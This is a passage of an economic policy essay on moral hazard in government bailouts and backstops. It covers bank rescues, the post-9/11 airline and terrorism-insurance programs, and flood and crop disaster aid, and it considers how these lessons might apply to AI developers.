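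*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* finds the opposite, that savings banks took more risk after the same reform. It attributes their higher borrowing costs to the larger state banks in their network, which had also lost their guarantees, rather than to closer monitoring by lenders. A guarantee raises a bank's future profits and so gives it more to lose by gambling, which means that removing the guarantee can make the bank less careful. Gropp and colleagues acknowledge that the theory allows either result, but their finding is somewhat more convincing because they have data on individual borrowers and an unaffected comparison group.

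The case involved a written guarantee of small banks, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Gropp and colleagues consider the banks' small size an advantage, because lenders to a huge bank might still expect an unwritten guarantee after the written one ended. This is also the main reason a law denying support to a large AI developer might not have the same effect.

The best evidence on what banks do after a rescue comes from TARP. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compared banks approved for public capital with banks that applied and were rejected, using data on mortgages and corporate loans to account for differences in loan demand. Banks that received capital went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities.

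The rescued banks mostly took the extra risk within the same class of asset, so regulators' capital ratios did not reveal it. A loan to a risky company, for instance, can require the same capital as a loan to a sound one. The banks looked better capitalized, but their volatility and risk of default rose.

The comparison with rejected applicants is helpful but imperfect. Officials did not choose banks at random, and they may have noticed differences that the data don't capture. The government also wanted rescued banks to lend, so it may have asked for some of the extra risk. The study covers behavior after banks received public money, so it cannot show how much risk the expectation of a rescue had encouraged before 2008. It also excluded the largest banks, according to Esade's *Risky business*.

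On balance, the studies indicate that protection probably increased risk-taking, but they don't show by how much at the giant banks that mattered most in 2008. They also measure risks that fall largely on a bank's own lenders and insurers, not on outsiders.

### Making failure survivable

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose stated aims included ending "too big to fail" and bailouts. The act also tried to reduce the damage a bank's failure would cause, so that a future government would have less reason to bail one out. A promise alone would not have achieved much, for the reasons Kydland and Prescott gave.

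Under the act, large banks must write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without destabilizing the financial system. The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans. If a plan isn't credible and the bank doesn't fix it, the regulators can impose tougher requirements or eventually order the bank to sell parts of its business.

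If ordinary bankruptcy would still be too dangerous, the act provides for *orderly liquidation*. The FDIC takes control of the failing company and can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going. It must then recover the money from the company's assets or, if those are not enough, from other large financial companies. The FDIC prefers to take over only the parent company and keep its banking subsidiaries open, so that customers can still make payments.

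For that to work, somebody other than depositors has to absorb the losses. Later rules therefore require the biggest banks' parent companies to issue long-term debt that regulators can turn into shares, a process called *bail-in*. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of assets. It owes $820 billion to depositors and other lenders and $100 billion to holders of this special debt, which leaves $80 billion for shareholders. If it loses $90 billion, it is insolvent by $10 billion. Wiping out the shareholders and converting the special debt into new shares leaves:

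*$910 billion of assets − $820 billion of other debts = $90 billion of capital*

The old shareholders have lost everything, and the holders of the special debt now own shares worth about $90 billion in place of their $100 billion claim. The bank is solvent again, and neither depositors nor taxpayers have paid. Investors who buy such debt also have good reason to check how risky the bank is before they lend.

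In the numerical example from the first section, the government rescued a developer because a $40 billion rescue was cheaper than a $60 billion disruption. If a resolution plan cut the disruption to $20 billion, the same government would refuse, because the rescue would then cost more than the disruption.

Several experts doubt that the plan will work as intended. Lubben and Wilmarth, in *Too Big and Unable to Fail*, express "significant doubts" about orderly liquidation and loss-absorbing debt. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* acknowledges progress but lists unresolved questions, including how to handle a bank with essential operations in several countries and where to find cash while the bank is being reorganized. Duffie wonders whether governments will have the resolve to use bail-in when a very large bank is close to failure.

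The act also limits the Fed's emergency lending to broad programs, so it can't simply repeat the loan to AIG. Anginer told the Senate Banking Committee in 2014 that this left room for a disguised rescue, because the Fed could open a program to a whole group of firms to help one of them. Congress could also change the law again.

### What lenders believed afterwards

Expectations of a rescue seem to have fallen, but not by much. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimated the chance that the government would rescue a large US bank if it became insolvent, using financial statements and the prices of shares, options and debt for six giant banks from 2001 to 2022. Share and option prices help show how close a bank is to insolvency, while the interest rate on its debt also depends on whether lenders expect to be paid if it becomes insolvent. Using both makes it possible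 to estimate the expectation of a rescue separately from the risk of failure. Fannie Mae's borrowing advantage was difficult to interpret because it combined the two.

*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) estimates that before the 2008 crisis, market prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let a large bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to about 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%. On average, the paper's model still implies about an 87% chance of rescue.

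When the chance of a rescue fell from 95% to 87%, the chance of no rescue rose from 5% to 13%. For a bank with a given risk of insolvency, a creditor's expected loss is roughly proportional to the chance of no rescue, so it became about 2.6 times as large. In line with this, Berndt and colleagues find that the extra interest the banks paid large investors, compared with a risk-free borrower, rose by roughly 170% after accounting for the banks' risk of insolvency. Even when lenders think a rescue is very likely, making it slightly less likely can give a company a much stronger reason to be careful.

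The direction of this change is more reliable than the exact percentages. These probabilities are inferred from prices, so they include any extra return investors demand for bearing risk, and 87% is not necessarily what investors actually forecast. The estimates also depend heavily on the model. In an earlier version of the same research, which Duffie described in 2020, the estimated chance of rescue fell from 65% to about 20%.

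It is also hard to know how much of the change Dodd-Frank caused, because lenders had seen Lehman's creditors lose money and new rules had made banks safer in other ways. Anginer, using different methods, testified that Dodd-Frank had not significantly changed bailout expectations. One method compared debt that the government had explicitly guaranteed with other debt from the same firm, which avoids the need to find a similar company. The results may be compatible, because Anginer testified before US regulators had finished the rules on loss-absorbing debt, and Berndt and colleagues' estimates kept changing for years after the crisis.

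### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the US, with about $209 billion in assets, and many of its customers were technology start-ups. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, after the bank announced that it had sold some of the bonds at a loss, customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and on March 12 they closed Signature Bank in New York.

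The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000. At Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, around nine tenths of deposits were above the limit, because businesses kept their payroll and operating money there. By law, depositors would normally have had to wait for whatever the FDIC could recover from the banks' assets to get back money above the limit. Instead, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced on Sunday, March 12, 2023, that every depositor would have access to all their money on Monday. They used a legal exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system. The Fed also offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, even if the bonds were worth less.

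The government did not protect shareholders or the holders of certain unsecured debts, and it removed the senior managers. The law required the FDIC to charge banks rather than taxpayers for the cost of the exception, which the FDIC estimated in November 2023 at $16.3 billion. For an initial period of two years, it set a yearly fee of 0.134% on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so most small banks paid nothing. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would pay $134 million a year.

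In the terms used here, the rescue was a bailout of creditors, paid for by other banks, because depositors above the insurance limit are creditors and they received protection that nobody had promised them. Lucas, however, would not count a rescue as a bailout if there is a credible way to recover its full cost from the industry afterwards.

A fee collected afterwards protects taxpayers but does less to discourage risk-taking than one charged beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank, which caused much of the cost, no longer existed to pay the fee, and what other banks paid depended on their uninsured deposits, not on how likely they were to fail. Lucas notes that charging an industry afterwards can be the best method when nobody can estimate the risk beforehand, provided moral hazard is not an important concern. An AI catastrophe would probably meet the first condition but not the second.

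These rescues don't contradict the estimates by Berndt and colleagues. Their data end before 2023, and the two banks were far smaller than the very large banks in the study and did not have to issue loss-absorbing debt. Some of Silicon Valley Bank's bondholders took losses, broadly as the estimates would suggest. But the episode shows that the government may abandon a published limit on protection within days, even for banks few people had thought too big to fail, so a customer with $10 million in one account would now have less reason to move it.

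Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, failed the same month. It was on the international list of banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system, and regulators had spent years preparing for such an event. But the Swiss government helped its rival UBS buy it in an emergency takeover instead of letting it go through the prepared bail-in. So there is still no encouraging evidence that a government will put a giant bank through resolution when a rescue is available.

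### A resolution plan for an AI developer

Still, lenders became less sure of a rescue in the years when governments were making bank failures easier to survive. The disclaimers on Fannie Mae's securities never had as much effect on lenders' expectations. A government that wants AI investors to believe a no-bailout promise might therefore start by identifying who could not manage for a week if a particular developer closed.

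A living will for a frontier AI developer could list those customers and explain how to keep serving them under new management. Whoever took over would need the model, enough computing power to run it, and engineers who understood it. Customers could also prepare by making sure their software works with a competitor's model. That would be the closest equivalent to moving a failed bank's accounts to another bank, as the FDIC did with most of Silicon Valley Bank's business two weeks after it closed.

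A bank's payment system usually still works on the day the bank becomes insolvent, but after an AI catastrophe, the model itself may be what failed, and keeping it running could cause more harm. Competitors' models might share the same weakness. In that case, the plan has to cover how a hospital would manage with the model switched off, perhaps by using an older system or going back to human staff, if it still employs enough.

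Loss-absorbing debt would also need a different design. Bail-in makes a bank solvent by canceling what it owes to investors, but an AI developer might owe most of its money to people it had injured. Governments could require developers to issue bonds that rank behind those people's claims. $30 billion of such bonds would leave up to $30 billion more for victims than if bondholders had an equal claim. Buyers would also want a higher interest rate from a developer they thought careless. But the bonds could not cover $1 trillion of damage, and a government under pressure to help victims might still have to pay the rest.

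## The September 11 attacks: from emergency rescue to a standing terrorism backstop

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Most of the dead were not passengers, but their families could sue American Airlines and United Airlines for letting the hijackers board, possibly for more than the airlines were worth. Congress therefore had to decide what to do about a company's victims as well as its creditors, an issue that had hardly arisen in the bank rescues. It improvised a response within two weeks and created a standing program for future attacks a year later, so the United States has tried both an ad hoc rescue and an explicit backstop for the same risk.

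### Eleven days

The government grounded civilian flights for two days after the attacks. Many passengers stayed away when flights resumed, and insurers notified the airlines that they were canceling most coverage for damage terrorists might cause on the ground. Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on September 21, and President George W. Bush signed it the next day.

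The act set aside $5 billion for grants, and the Transportation Department paid out about $4.6 billion of it to some 400 carriers. Each airline received the smaller of two amounts: its losses up to the end of 2001, or a share based on how much it had been flying. Airlines did not have to show that they would fail without the money.

Congress was stricter about loans. It authorized up to $10 billion of guarantees but left the decisions to a board, which asked for collateral, fees and often the right to buy shares. The board guaranteed only about $1.6 billion, for six airlines. In December 2002 it turned down United, which filed for bankruptcy within days and kept flying. Bankruptcy law lets an airline go on selling tickets while it renegotiates its debts, so the board could refuse United without stranding its passengers. Living wills are meant to let bank regulators refuse a bailout in the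 same way. Congress still rescued the whole airline industry again in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Fewer lawsuits in exchange for compensation

The act also capped the two airlines' liability at the insurance they already had, about $1.5 billion per plane, or $6 billion in all. Two months later Congress gave similar protection to aircraft makers, airports and the owners of the World Trade Center. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) puts the attacks' cost to insurers at $32.5 billion. If courts had held the airlines responsible for all of that, their insurance would not have covered most of it, though no jury ever decided whether they had been negligent.

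A liability limit imposed after a loss works much like a bailout, although it provides no money, loan or guarantee. It protects a company's shareholders and lenders at the expense of people with claims against the company, and the cost never appears in the federal budget.

Congress made up for the limit by creating the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, with no ceiling on total payments. The injured and the families of the dead could claim money from the government without proving that anyone was at fault. In return, they gave up the right to sue anyone except the terrorists and their accomplices.

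Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, based death awards mainly on each victim's lost earnings and added standard sums for suffering. By the time the fund closed in 2004, it had awarded about $7 billion, $6 billion of it for 2,880 deaths and the rest for 2,680 injuries. Death awards averaged about $2 million and ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. About 97% of eligible families joined, and fewer than 100 sued instead. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who had fallen ill from the dust and debris, and their awards have since exceeded the original $7 billion.

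The act required Feinberg to subtract life insurance and pensions from each award. A family with a $1 million life policy could therefore receive nearly $1 million less than an otherwise identical family without one. As in Clarke and Wren-Lewis's model, people who expected such a fund would have a reason to skip life insurance. But hardly anyone could have expected the fund in 2001, because the government had never offered anything like it.

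### Victims without a fund

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people, injuring about 700 and damaging 324 buildings. Congress did not set up a compensation fund. The families relied on donations, ordinary programs for crime victims and, if the dead had worked for the federal government, federal workers' compensation. Some families later asked to join the September 11 fund, but Congress did not add them. The original fund also left out the families of six people killed by a truck bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993.

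These families had lost as much as the families of 2001. The scale of the later attacks probably explains part of the difference in treatment, but in 2001 Congress also wanted to protect the airlines. The compensation fund was part of an airline rescue, and it helped the airlines by giving families a reason not to sue. In Oklahoma City, the government owned the main building, and the victims' claims did not threaten to bankrupt any company that Congress wanted to save.

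Feinberg later argued that Congress should not treat the fund as a precedent. If Congress did follow it after an AI catastrophe, victims might receive the most generous compensation when their claims endangered a developer that the government wanted to keep in business, and the arrangement would also protect that developer. But Congress might be less willing to shield a developer whose own model had malfunctioned than it was to shield airlines whose planes terrorists had used as weapons.

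### Why the reinsurers left

Before the attacks, US insurers neither charged extra for terrorism nor excluded it from ordinary business policies. They had never suffered a catastrophic terrorism loss and treated the risk as negligible. They also passed much of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Reinsurers paid about two thirds of the insured losses from the attacks, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

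Many reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism. They said they could not estimate the risk because there were few past attacks to learn from and terrorists change their methods and targets. This left insurers to bear the risk alone, and by early 2002, 45 states had let them exclude terrorism from most business policies. Workers' compensation was an exception, because state law requires it to cover injuries whatever the cause.

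The little cover that remained was very expensive. Before the attacks, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover had risen about 276-fold. The new premium would have matched expected losses if terrorists destroyed $150 million of the airport about once every 22 years. O'Hare paid because it could not operate without insurance. Many builders could not get a mortgage without it, and some projects stalled.

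Uncertainty about the odds can't fully explain such a price. In a survey that Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther cite, underwriters asked for only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much to insure a factory against an earthquake when the probability and losses were ambiguous. A shortage of money probably mattered too. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) point out in *Terrorism Insurance 2005* that the losses had reduced reinsurers' capital.

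If so, the market might have recovered without help as investors put in new money. Insurance had gone through such crises before, according to a Cato Institute article. Some liability cover became unavailable in the 1980s, and reinsurers pulled out of catastrophe cover after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Jaffee and Russell (2007) also questioned why terrorism should be uninsurable. Nobody can know how quickly private cover would have returned, because Congress stepped in about 14 months after the attacks.

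Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther argue that even if the government had done nothing, it would probably have had to rescue firms after another attack because so many were uninsured. The government was therefore already providing an implicit backstop, and it had to decide whether to set terms for it.

### The terms

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover on much the same terms as their cover for other risks. The act does not regulate the price, and businesses can decline. In return, the Treasury reinsures the insurers and charges them nothing in advance.

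The Treasury pays only if its secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first covers its own losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the relevant types of insurance. The Treasury pays 80% of losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the rest. Payments by the insurers and the Treasury together stop at $100 billion a year.

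Suppose five insurers each earned $10 billion in premiums last year, and an attack costs each of them $7 billion. Each pays the first $2 billion itself, and the Treasury's payment to each is:

*0.8 × ($7 billion − $2 billion) = $4 billion*

The table adds up the payments for this attack and for a larger one that costs 20 such insurers $5 billion each.

| | $35 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
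|---|---|---|
| **Insurers' retentions** | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| **Insurers' 20% share above them** | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| **Treasury's payment** | $20 billion | $48 billion |
| **Part the Treasury must recover** | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |
| **Amount it must collect, at 140%** | $28 billion | $9.4 billion |
| **Part it may leave to taxpayers** | none | $41.3 billion |

The last three rows show *recoupment*, in which the Treasury gets money back through a surcharge on business insurance. Under the law, the insurance industry and its customers are supposed to bear the first $58.7 billion of losses in 2026. In the smaller attack, insurers have paid only $15 billion, so the Treasury must recover its whole $20 billion plus another 40%. In the larger attack, insurers have paid $52 billion, so the Treasury must recover only $6.7 billion to bring the total to $58.7 billion, and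 it can choose whether to recover the rest of what it paid.

All businesses that buy the relevant types of insurance pay the surcharge, even if they declined terrorism cover. The $28 billion in the smaller example is almost 9% of the $327 billion of premiums that insurers reported for 2025, although the Treasury could spread it over more than one year. Like the fee that banks paid after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the surcharge is collected after the loss, so it doesn't reward anyone for having been careful.

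The Treasury has also asked insurers to estimate what particular attacks would cost them. For 2026 it described a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. By the insurers' estimates, they would owe about $14.6 billion, nearly 90% of it for cyber losses, and the Treasury would cover about $4.8 billion and later recover all of it.

Captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves, earn only about 5% of the relevant premiums but would receive almost half of the Treasury's money in that scenario. The retention depends on an insurer's premiums rather than on how much it could lose, so a captive that collects little in premiums but covers one very valuable site would get federal money after absorbing only a small part of a large loss. An AI backstop with the same formula would have the same weakness if developers insured themselves through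 captives.

The existing program would not cover most AI accidents. To certify an attack, the secretary must find that one or more people committed it to coerce the US population or government. A payment network crash caused by a model's mistake would not qualify, and an attack by criminals who used a model purely to make money probably wouldn't either.

### A temporary program

Congress meant the program to last three years, until private insurers could manage without it. It has since renewed the program four times, most recently until the end of 2027. The House passed another renewal by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026, and the Senate passed its own version unanimously on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both versions would extend the program to 2034, but they set different thresholds, so the two chambers still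 had to agree on one text (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

Ending the program is hard partly because insurers plan around it. Senator Crapo's office says in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* that when the program lapsed briefly at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, and businesses lost their terrorism cover without notice. Crapo wants the program renewed, and because everyone expected Congress to fix the lapse within weeks, it is weak evidence of what insurers would do if the program ended for good. Still, legislators who fear a sudden loss of cover have a good reason to vote for another extension.

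Congress made the program less generous over the years. Insurers' retentions began at 1% of premiums and reached 20% in 2007. The federal share of losses above those retentions fell from 85% to 80% between 2015 and 2020. The original program also had no $200 million threshold. The Treasury saw no disruption from the later changes, which suggests that insurers had not needed all of the earlier help.

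The government did end another part of its 2001 response, the terrorism and war insurance it began selling to airlines when private insurers canceled their coverage. Congress let that program expire in December 2014, and the airlines went back to private insurers. A temporary backstop can therefore end, although this one charged premiums and covered a much smaller market.

### What happened to insurance

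In 2003, the program's first full year, 27% of business policies included terrorism cover, according to the Treasury. By 2006 about 60% did. The price fell too, and in recent years terrorism cover has made up less than 3% of the premium on policies that charge for it. Almost a third of policies, measured by premium, include it at no extra charge.

It is hard to tell how much of this the program caused. The US has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, so insurers and reinsurers have had more than 20 years to rebuild their capital and confidence, and some of the growth might have happened anyway. But cover was scarce before the act and became available soon after it, and insurers with free federal reinsurance and a legal duty to offer cover could hardly have offered less than before. The program probably at least sped up the recovery.

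In 2025, 76% of policies included terrorism cover, but many of those belong to small businesses. Measured by the value of property insured, the share was only 41%, down from 51% in 2024. The Treasury could not tell whether the drop came from changes in the wider insurance market or from businesses' own choices. Some businesses may be counting on a rescue, but others may think an attack unlikely.

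Insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting captive insurers. The Treasury carried part of the risk throughout but received none of the premiums. The program has cost taxpayers little so far because no attack has led to a claim on it. As with the bank rescues, the protection was still valuable even if it ends up costing nothing.

Free reinsurance may also have made insurers less careful. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) used data on policies bought by hundreds of firms. It found that US insurers were much less diversified in terrorism insurance, which the government backs, than in property insurance, which it doesn't. An insurer that covers many towers in one city can lose heavily in a single attack, but the Treasury pays most of the losses above the insurer's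 retention.

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky are right to call this only "tentative evidence for moral hazard". Terrorism risk is more concentrated than fire risk, and so is demand for terrorism cover. In 2015, 72% of large firms in the Northeast bought it, compared with 54% in the South. An insurer could end up with a concentrated portfolio just by selling to the businesses that wanted to buy. Comparing two kinds of insurance within one country avoids differences between national laws, but it can't separate the effect of the backstop from other differences between fire and terrorism risk.

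Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther also cite a comparison of 2,600 large companies in the US and Germany in 2006, which found that German companies paid two to four times as much for terrorism insurance. Free federal reinsurance in the US may be part of the reason, but they warn that the two countries' programs and coverage differ, and they call the results puzzling.

### Precautions and the largest losses

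Even if every insurer behaved perfectly, the program would do little to prevent attacks. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther say that it gives nobody an incentive to reduce risk, because Congress focused on how insurers and the government would share the losses. An insurer could still offer a discount for a building with better security. But the Treasury charges insurers nothing up front, however careful they are, and any later surcharge also ignores how well a business had protected itself.

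Discouraging precautions may not matter very much for terrorism. A landlord can hire guards and screen visitors but has no control over who plans an attack, and better security at one building may only send the attackers to another. An AI developer controls far more of the risk. It decides how to train a model, how long to test it and whether to release it, and taking more care does not shift the danger to a competitor's customers. A free backstop modeled on the terrorism program would therefore discourage precautions that matter much more.

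The program also doesn't settle who would pay for some of the worst attacks. Insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows it. Outside workers' compensation, the program was not designed to support people who are hurt or bereaved, so they might again depend on whether Congress created a fund. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther estimate that a small nuclear bomb in New York would cause about $552 billion in losses. Insurers and the Treasury would stop paying at $100 billion, and the act leaves Congress to decide after the attack who, if anyone, pays for the rest.

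## Floods and crops: does expected disaster aid make people insure less?

Floods and crop failures happen somewhere in the United States every year, and the government records who received aid and how much insurance people bought. These records are the best evidence on whether people insure less because they expect free aid. Economists have had to study terrorism insurance and giant banks using market prices or a handful of events, because no attack has yet led to a claim on the terrorism program and giant banks rarely fail.

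At first glance, people seem to insure more when they expect disaster aid. In 2000 the economists Browne and Hoyt, who introduced the term charity hazard for the idea that expected aid discourages insurance, compared the 50 states over ten years and found that people bought more flood insurance where there was more federal disaster aid. They therefore dismissed the idea, according to *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021).

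Floods confound this comparison because they increase both aid and insurance purchases. A state with many hurricanes gets more aid, and its residents buy more insurance because they have seen floods. Insurance also affects aid, since fewer people need help where more have policies. The aid that Browne and Hoyt counted also included money for businesses and local governments, and for disasters other than floods.

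### Aid that follows politics

To separate these effects, economists need an *instrument*, which here means something that changes how much aid a place receives without otherwise affecting how much insurance people buy. Dam and Koetter used political factors as instruments to study German bank rescues. Suppose the same storm hits two similar counties, but one has a representative on a subcommittee that oversees the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and gets $4 million in aid instead of $3 million. If people in that county buy less insurance the next year, the extra aid is a more likely reason than the storm.

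Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, applied this method to US flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011, using membership of these subcommittees as the instrument. They found that when households received FEMA grants, average cover fell by $4,000 to $5,000 the following year, more than the average flood grant of $2,984.

The change is still small, at about 3% of average cover. A flood policy pays for damage up to a limit, so a family that lowers its limit from $150,000 to $145,500 loses nothing unless the damage exceeds $145,500. Even after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the average flood insurance claim paid was about $115,000, according to Wharton's *Recovering from Disasters*.

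Kousky and colleagues found no effect on the number of policies. They think this is probably because people who take the grants have to buy flood insurance, and they don't know what would happen without that rule. The rule may also help explain why *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2% more policies in a county the year after federal payouts. Congress doesn't attach the rule to all aid, though. Some recovery grants that states hand out don't require insurance unless the state adds that condition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Disaster Assistance* explains.

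Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect on insurance. Borrowers must repay a loan, so it spreads the cost of a flood over many years but leaves most of it with the household. The same would be true of a loan to an AI developer, provided the government really expected repayment.

The instrument is imperfect because legislators from flood-prone districts have good reasons to want a seat on these subcommittees, and FEMA runs both the flood insurance program and the grants. A subcommittee member might therefore affect insurance in ways unrelated to aid. Deryugina and Kirwan (2016) avoided relying on committee seats for a similar reason in their study of farmers, *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*

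### Going without insurance

Landry and colleagues asked whether people who expect aid are less likely to have any flood insurance. They used a 2010 survey of property owners near the Gulf Coast and dropped anyone who might have been required to buy insurance after receiving aid, which left 548 households. A third of them had flood insurance. About 62% were optimistic about getting a home repair grant after a disaster, meaning they rated their chances at 3 or more out of 5.

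In a simple comparison, the optimists were about 8 percentage points more likely to have insurance. When Landry and colleagues used past grants per resident in each county and the number of local legislators who had served on the FEMA subcommittees as instruments, the optimists were instead about 33 points less likely to have insurance. In other versions of the analysis, the gap was between 25 and 42 points.

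A gap of 33 points is very large when only 33% of households have insurance. Taken literally, it means that about 53% would have been insured if nobody had been optimistic about aid. The range of uncertainty runs from 9 to 57 points, so I trust the gap's direction much more than its size.

Past grants are also a flawed instrument, because counties that received a lot of money had usually just been through a storm, and storms normally lead people to buy insurance. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2016) found this effect after hurricanes. The flaw would therefore tend to make charity hazard look smaller than it is.

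*Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (Andor, Osberghaus and Simora, 2017) analyzed surveys of German homeowners from 2012 and 2014. In flood-prone areas, homeowners who expected help from the government or charities were about 9 percentage points less likely to report having flood insurance, but there was no consistent link elsewhere.

But homeowners who expected help were about 5 points more likely to have taken physical precautions, such as putting barriers at basement openings or fitting a flap that stops the sewer from backing up into the house. One likely reason is that German governments often give aid only to people without insurance, so homeowners can lose the aid by buying a policy but not by fitting a flap. A flap also protects things that money can't replace.

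These are only correlations, and cautious people may be more likely both to fit a flap and to find out about aid. Studies of physical precautions also don't all agree. Landry and colleagues cite one from New York City in which homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to have raised their houses above flood level.

### Farmers buy thinner cover

Crops are an even better test than floods, because Congress paid farmers ad hoc disaster aid every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion annually. Farmers could also buy crop insurance, and the government now pays about two thirds of the premium.

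Deryugina and Kirwan used as their instrument the share of a county's voters who chose a third-party candidate in the last presidential election. Politicians have reason to court these voters, who are easier to win over, and many Americans like to see farmers get help in a bad year. When a county's third-party share rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its disaster payments rose by about a third. Farm owners are less than 4% of the average county's population, so their own votes can't explain much of the increase.

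As with floods, aid and insurance rise together in the raw figures, but using the instrument reverses the result. When farmers expected 10% more aid, they spent about 2% less on premiums. They insured as much land as before but chose less generous plans.

Suppose a farmer expects a crop worth $500,000, but drought cuts it to $300,000. A plan with 75% coverage guarantees $375,000, so it pays $75,000. A plan with 65% coverage guarantees $325,000 and pays $25,000. Congress has usually let disaster payments add to this until the crop, insurance and aid together reach 95% of the expected value, or $475,000. The farmer could therefore receive up to $100,000 of aid with the 75% plan and $150,000 with the 65% plan. A farmer who trusts Congress to provide this aid has good reason to buy the cheaper 65% plan, but having no insurance would be riskier.

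Expected aid also seems to have changed how people farmed. When expected aid was 10% higher, farmers spent about 0.6% less on labor and 1.2% less on fertilizer, and the value of their harvest per acre was slightly lower. They may have made less effort to protect their crops, or may have switched to crops that need less work.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their methods, since the American results reverse once researchers account for the fact that disasters increase both aid and insurance. The rest may come from the rules for getting aid:

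| | Rule for aid | Response to aid |
|---|---|---|
| **US flood grants** (Kousky and colleagues) | Recipients must buy insurance | As many policies, with about 3% less cover |
| **German flood aid** (Andor and colleagues) | Often only for the uninsured | Fewer policies in flood-prone areas |
| **US crop aid** (Deryugina and Kirwan) | Tops up insurance | As much land insured, under less generous plans |

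### The relief ratchet

Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise (2011), in *The Risk of Ever-Growing Disaster Relief Expectations*, argue that each relief package makes the next one larger. Victims expect at least as much as the last victims got, and a politician who wants credit for generosity has to offer more. In their model, the government pays a rising share of uninsured losses, and more people count on relief as that share rises.

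In a hypothetical town of 1,000 houses, every flood does $100,000 of damage to each house. In the first flood, 400 houses have no insurance, and the government pays 20% of their losses, which costs $8 million. Some of the neighbors notice this aid and drop their policies. By the next flood, 500 houses have no insurance and the government pays 30% of their losses, which costs $15 million.

American politicians have long worried about this. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise quote a historian who found that, between 1789 and 1870, the most common argument in Congress against a relief petition was that granting it would set a precedent. The second most common argument for granting relief was that Congress had to follow an earlier precedent.

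Federal aid covered 6.2% of the damage from Hurricane Diane in 1955, about 23% after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and about 69% after Hurricane Ike in 2008. But the Cato Institute puts the share at 48.3% for Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, about twice the share for Hugo, so the rise has not been steady. Across 57 disasters from 1989 to 2008, the average was 33%.

Most of this money goes to state and local governments to clear debris and rebuild roads and public buildings, not to families. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise reply that expectations matter more than payments, because people who hear that Congress has approved billions may assume that some of it will reach them. That is plausible for families who have never applied for aid, but those who apply may learn otherwise. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), an early, Florida-only draft of the study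 by Kousky and colleagues, found that people bought more insurance where grants had been small. A disappointing grant may therefore work against the ratchet.

Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise recommend that the government announce a cap on relief and subsidize insurance. In their model, the cap saves more in the long run than subsidies alone, but the longer a government waits to introduce it, the longer the savings take to appear. A president who will leave office in a few years has little reason to accept the anger a cap would cause. Voters would also have to believe the government would stick to the cap after a terrible hurricane.

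### Insurance that was supposed to replace aid

Congress has tried to replace ad hoc aid with explicit programs. Between 1803 and 1947 it passed at least 128 separate relief acts. After ruinous floods on the Mississippi, private companies had stopped selling flood insurance by the end of 1928. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, partly to reduce the need for aid. Owners of new buildings were supposed to pay premiums that matched their risk, and communities had to restrict building on flood plains to join. Congress has never charged everyone the full price, and in 2014 it reversed many of the premium increases it had passed two years earlier.

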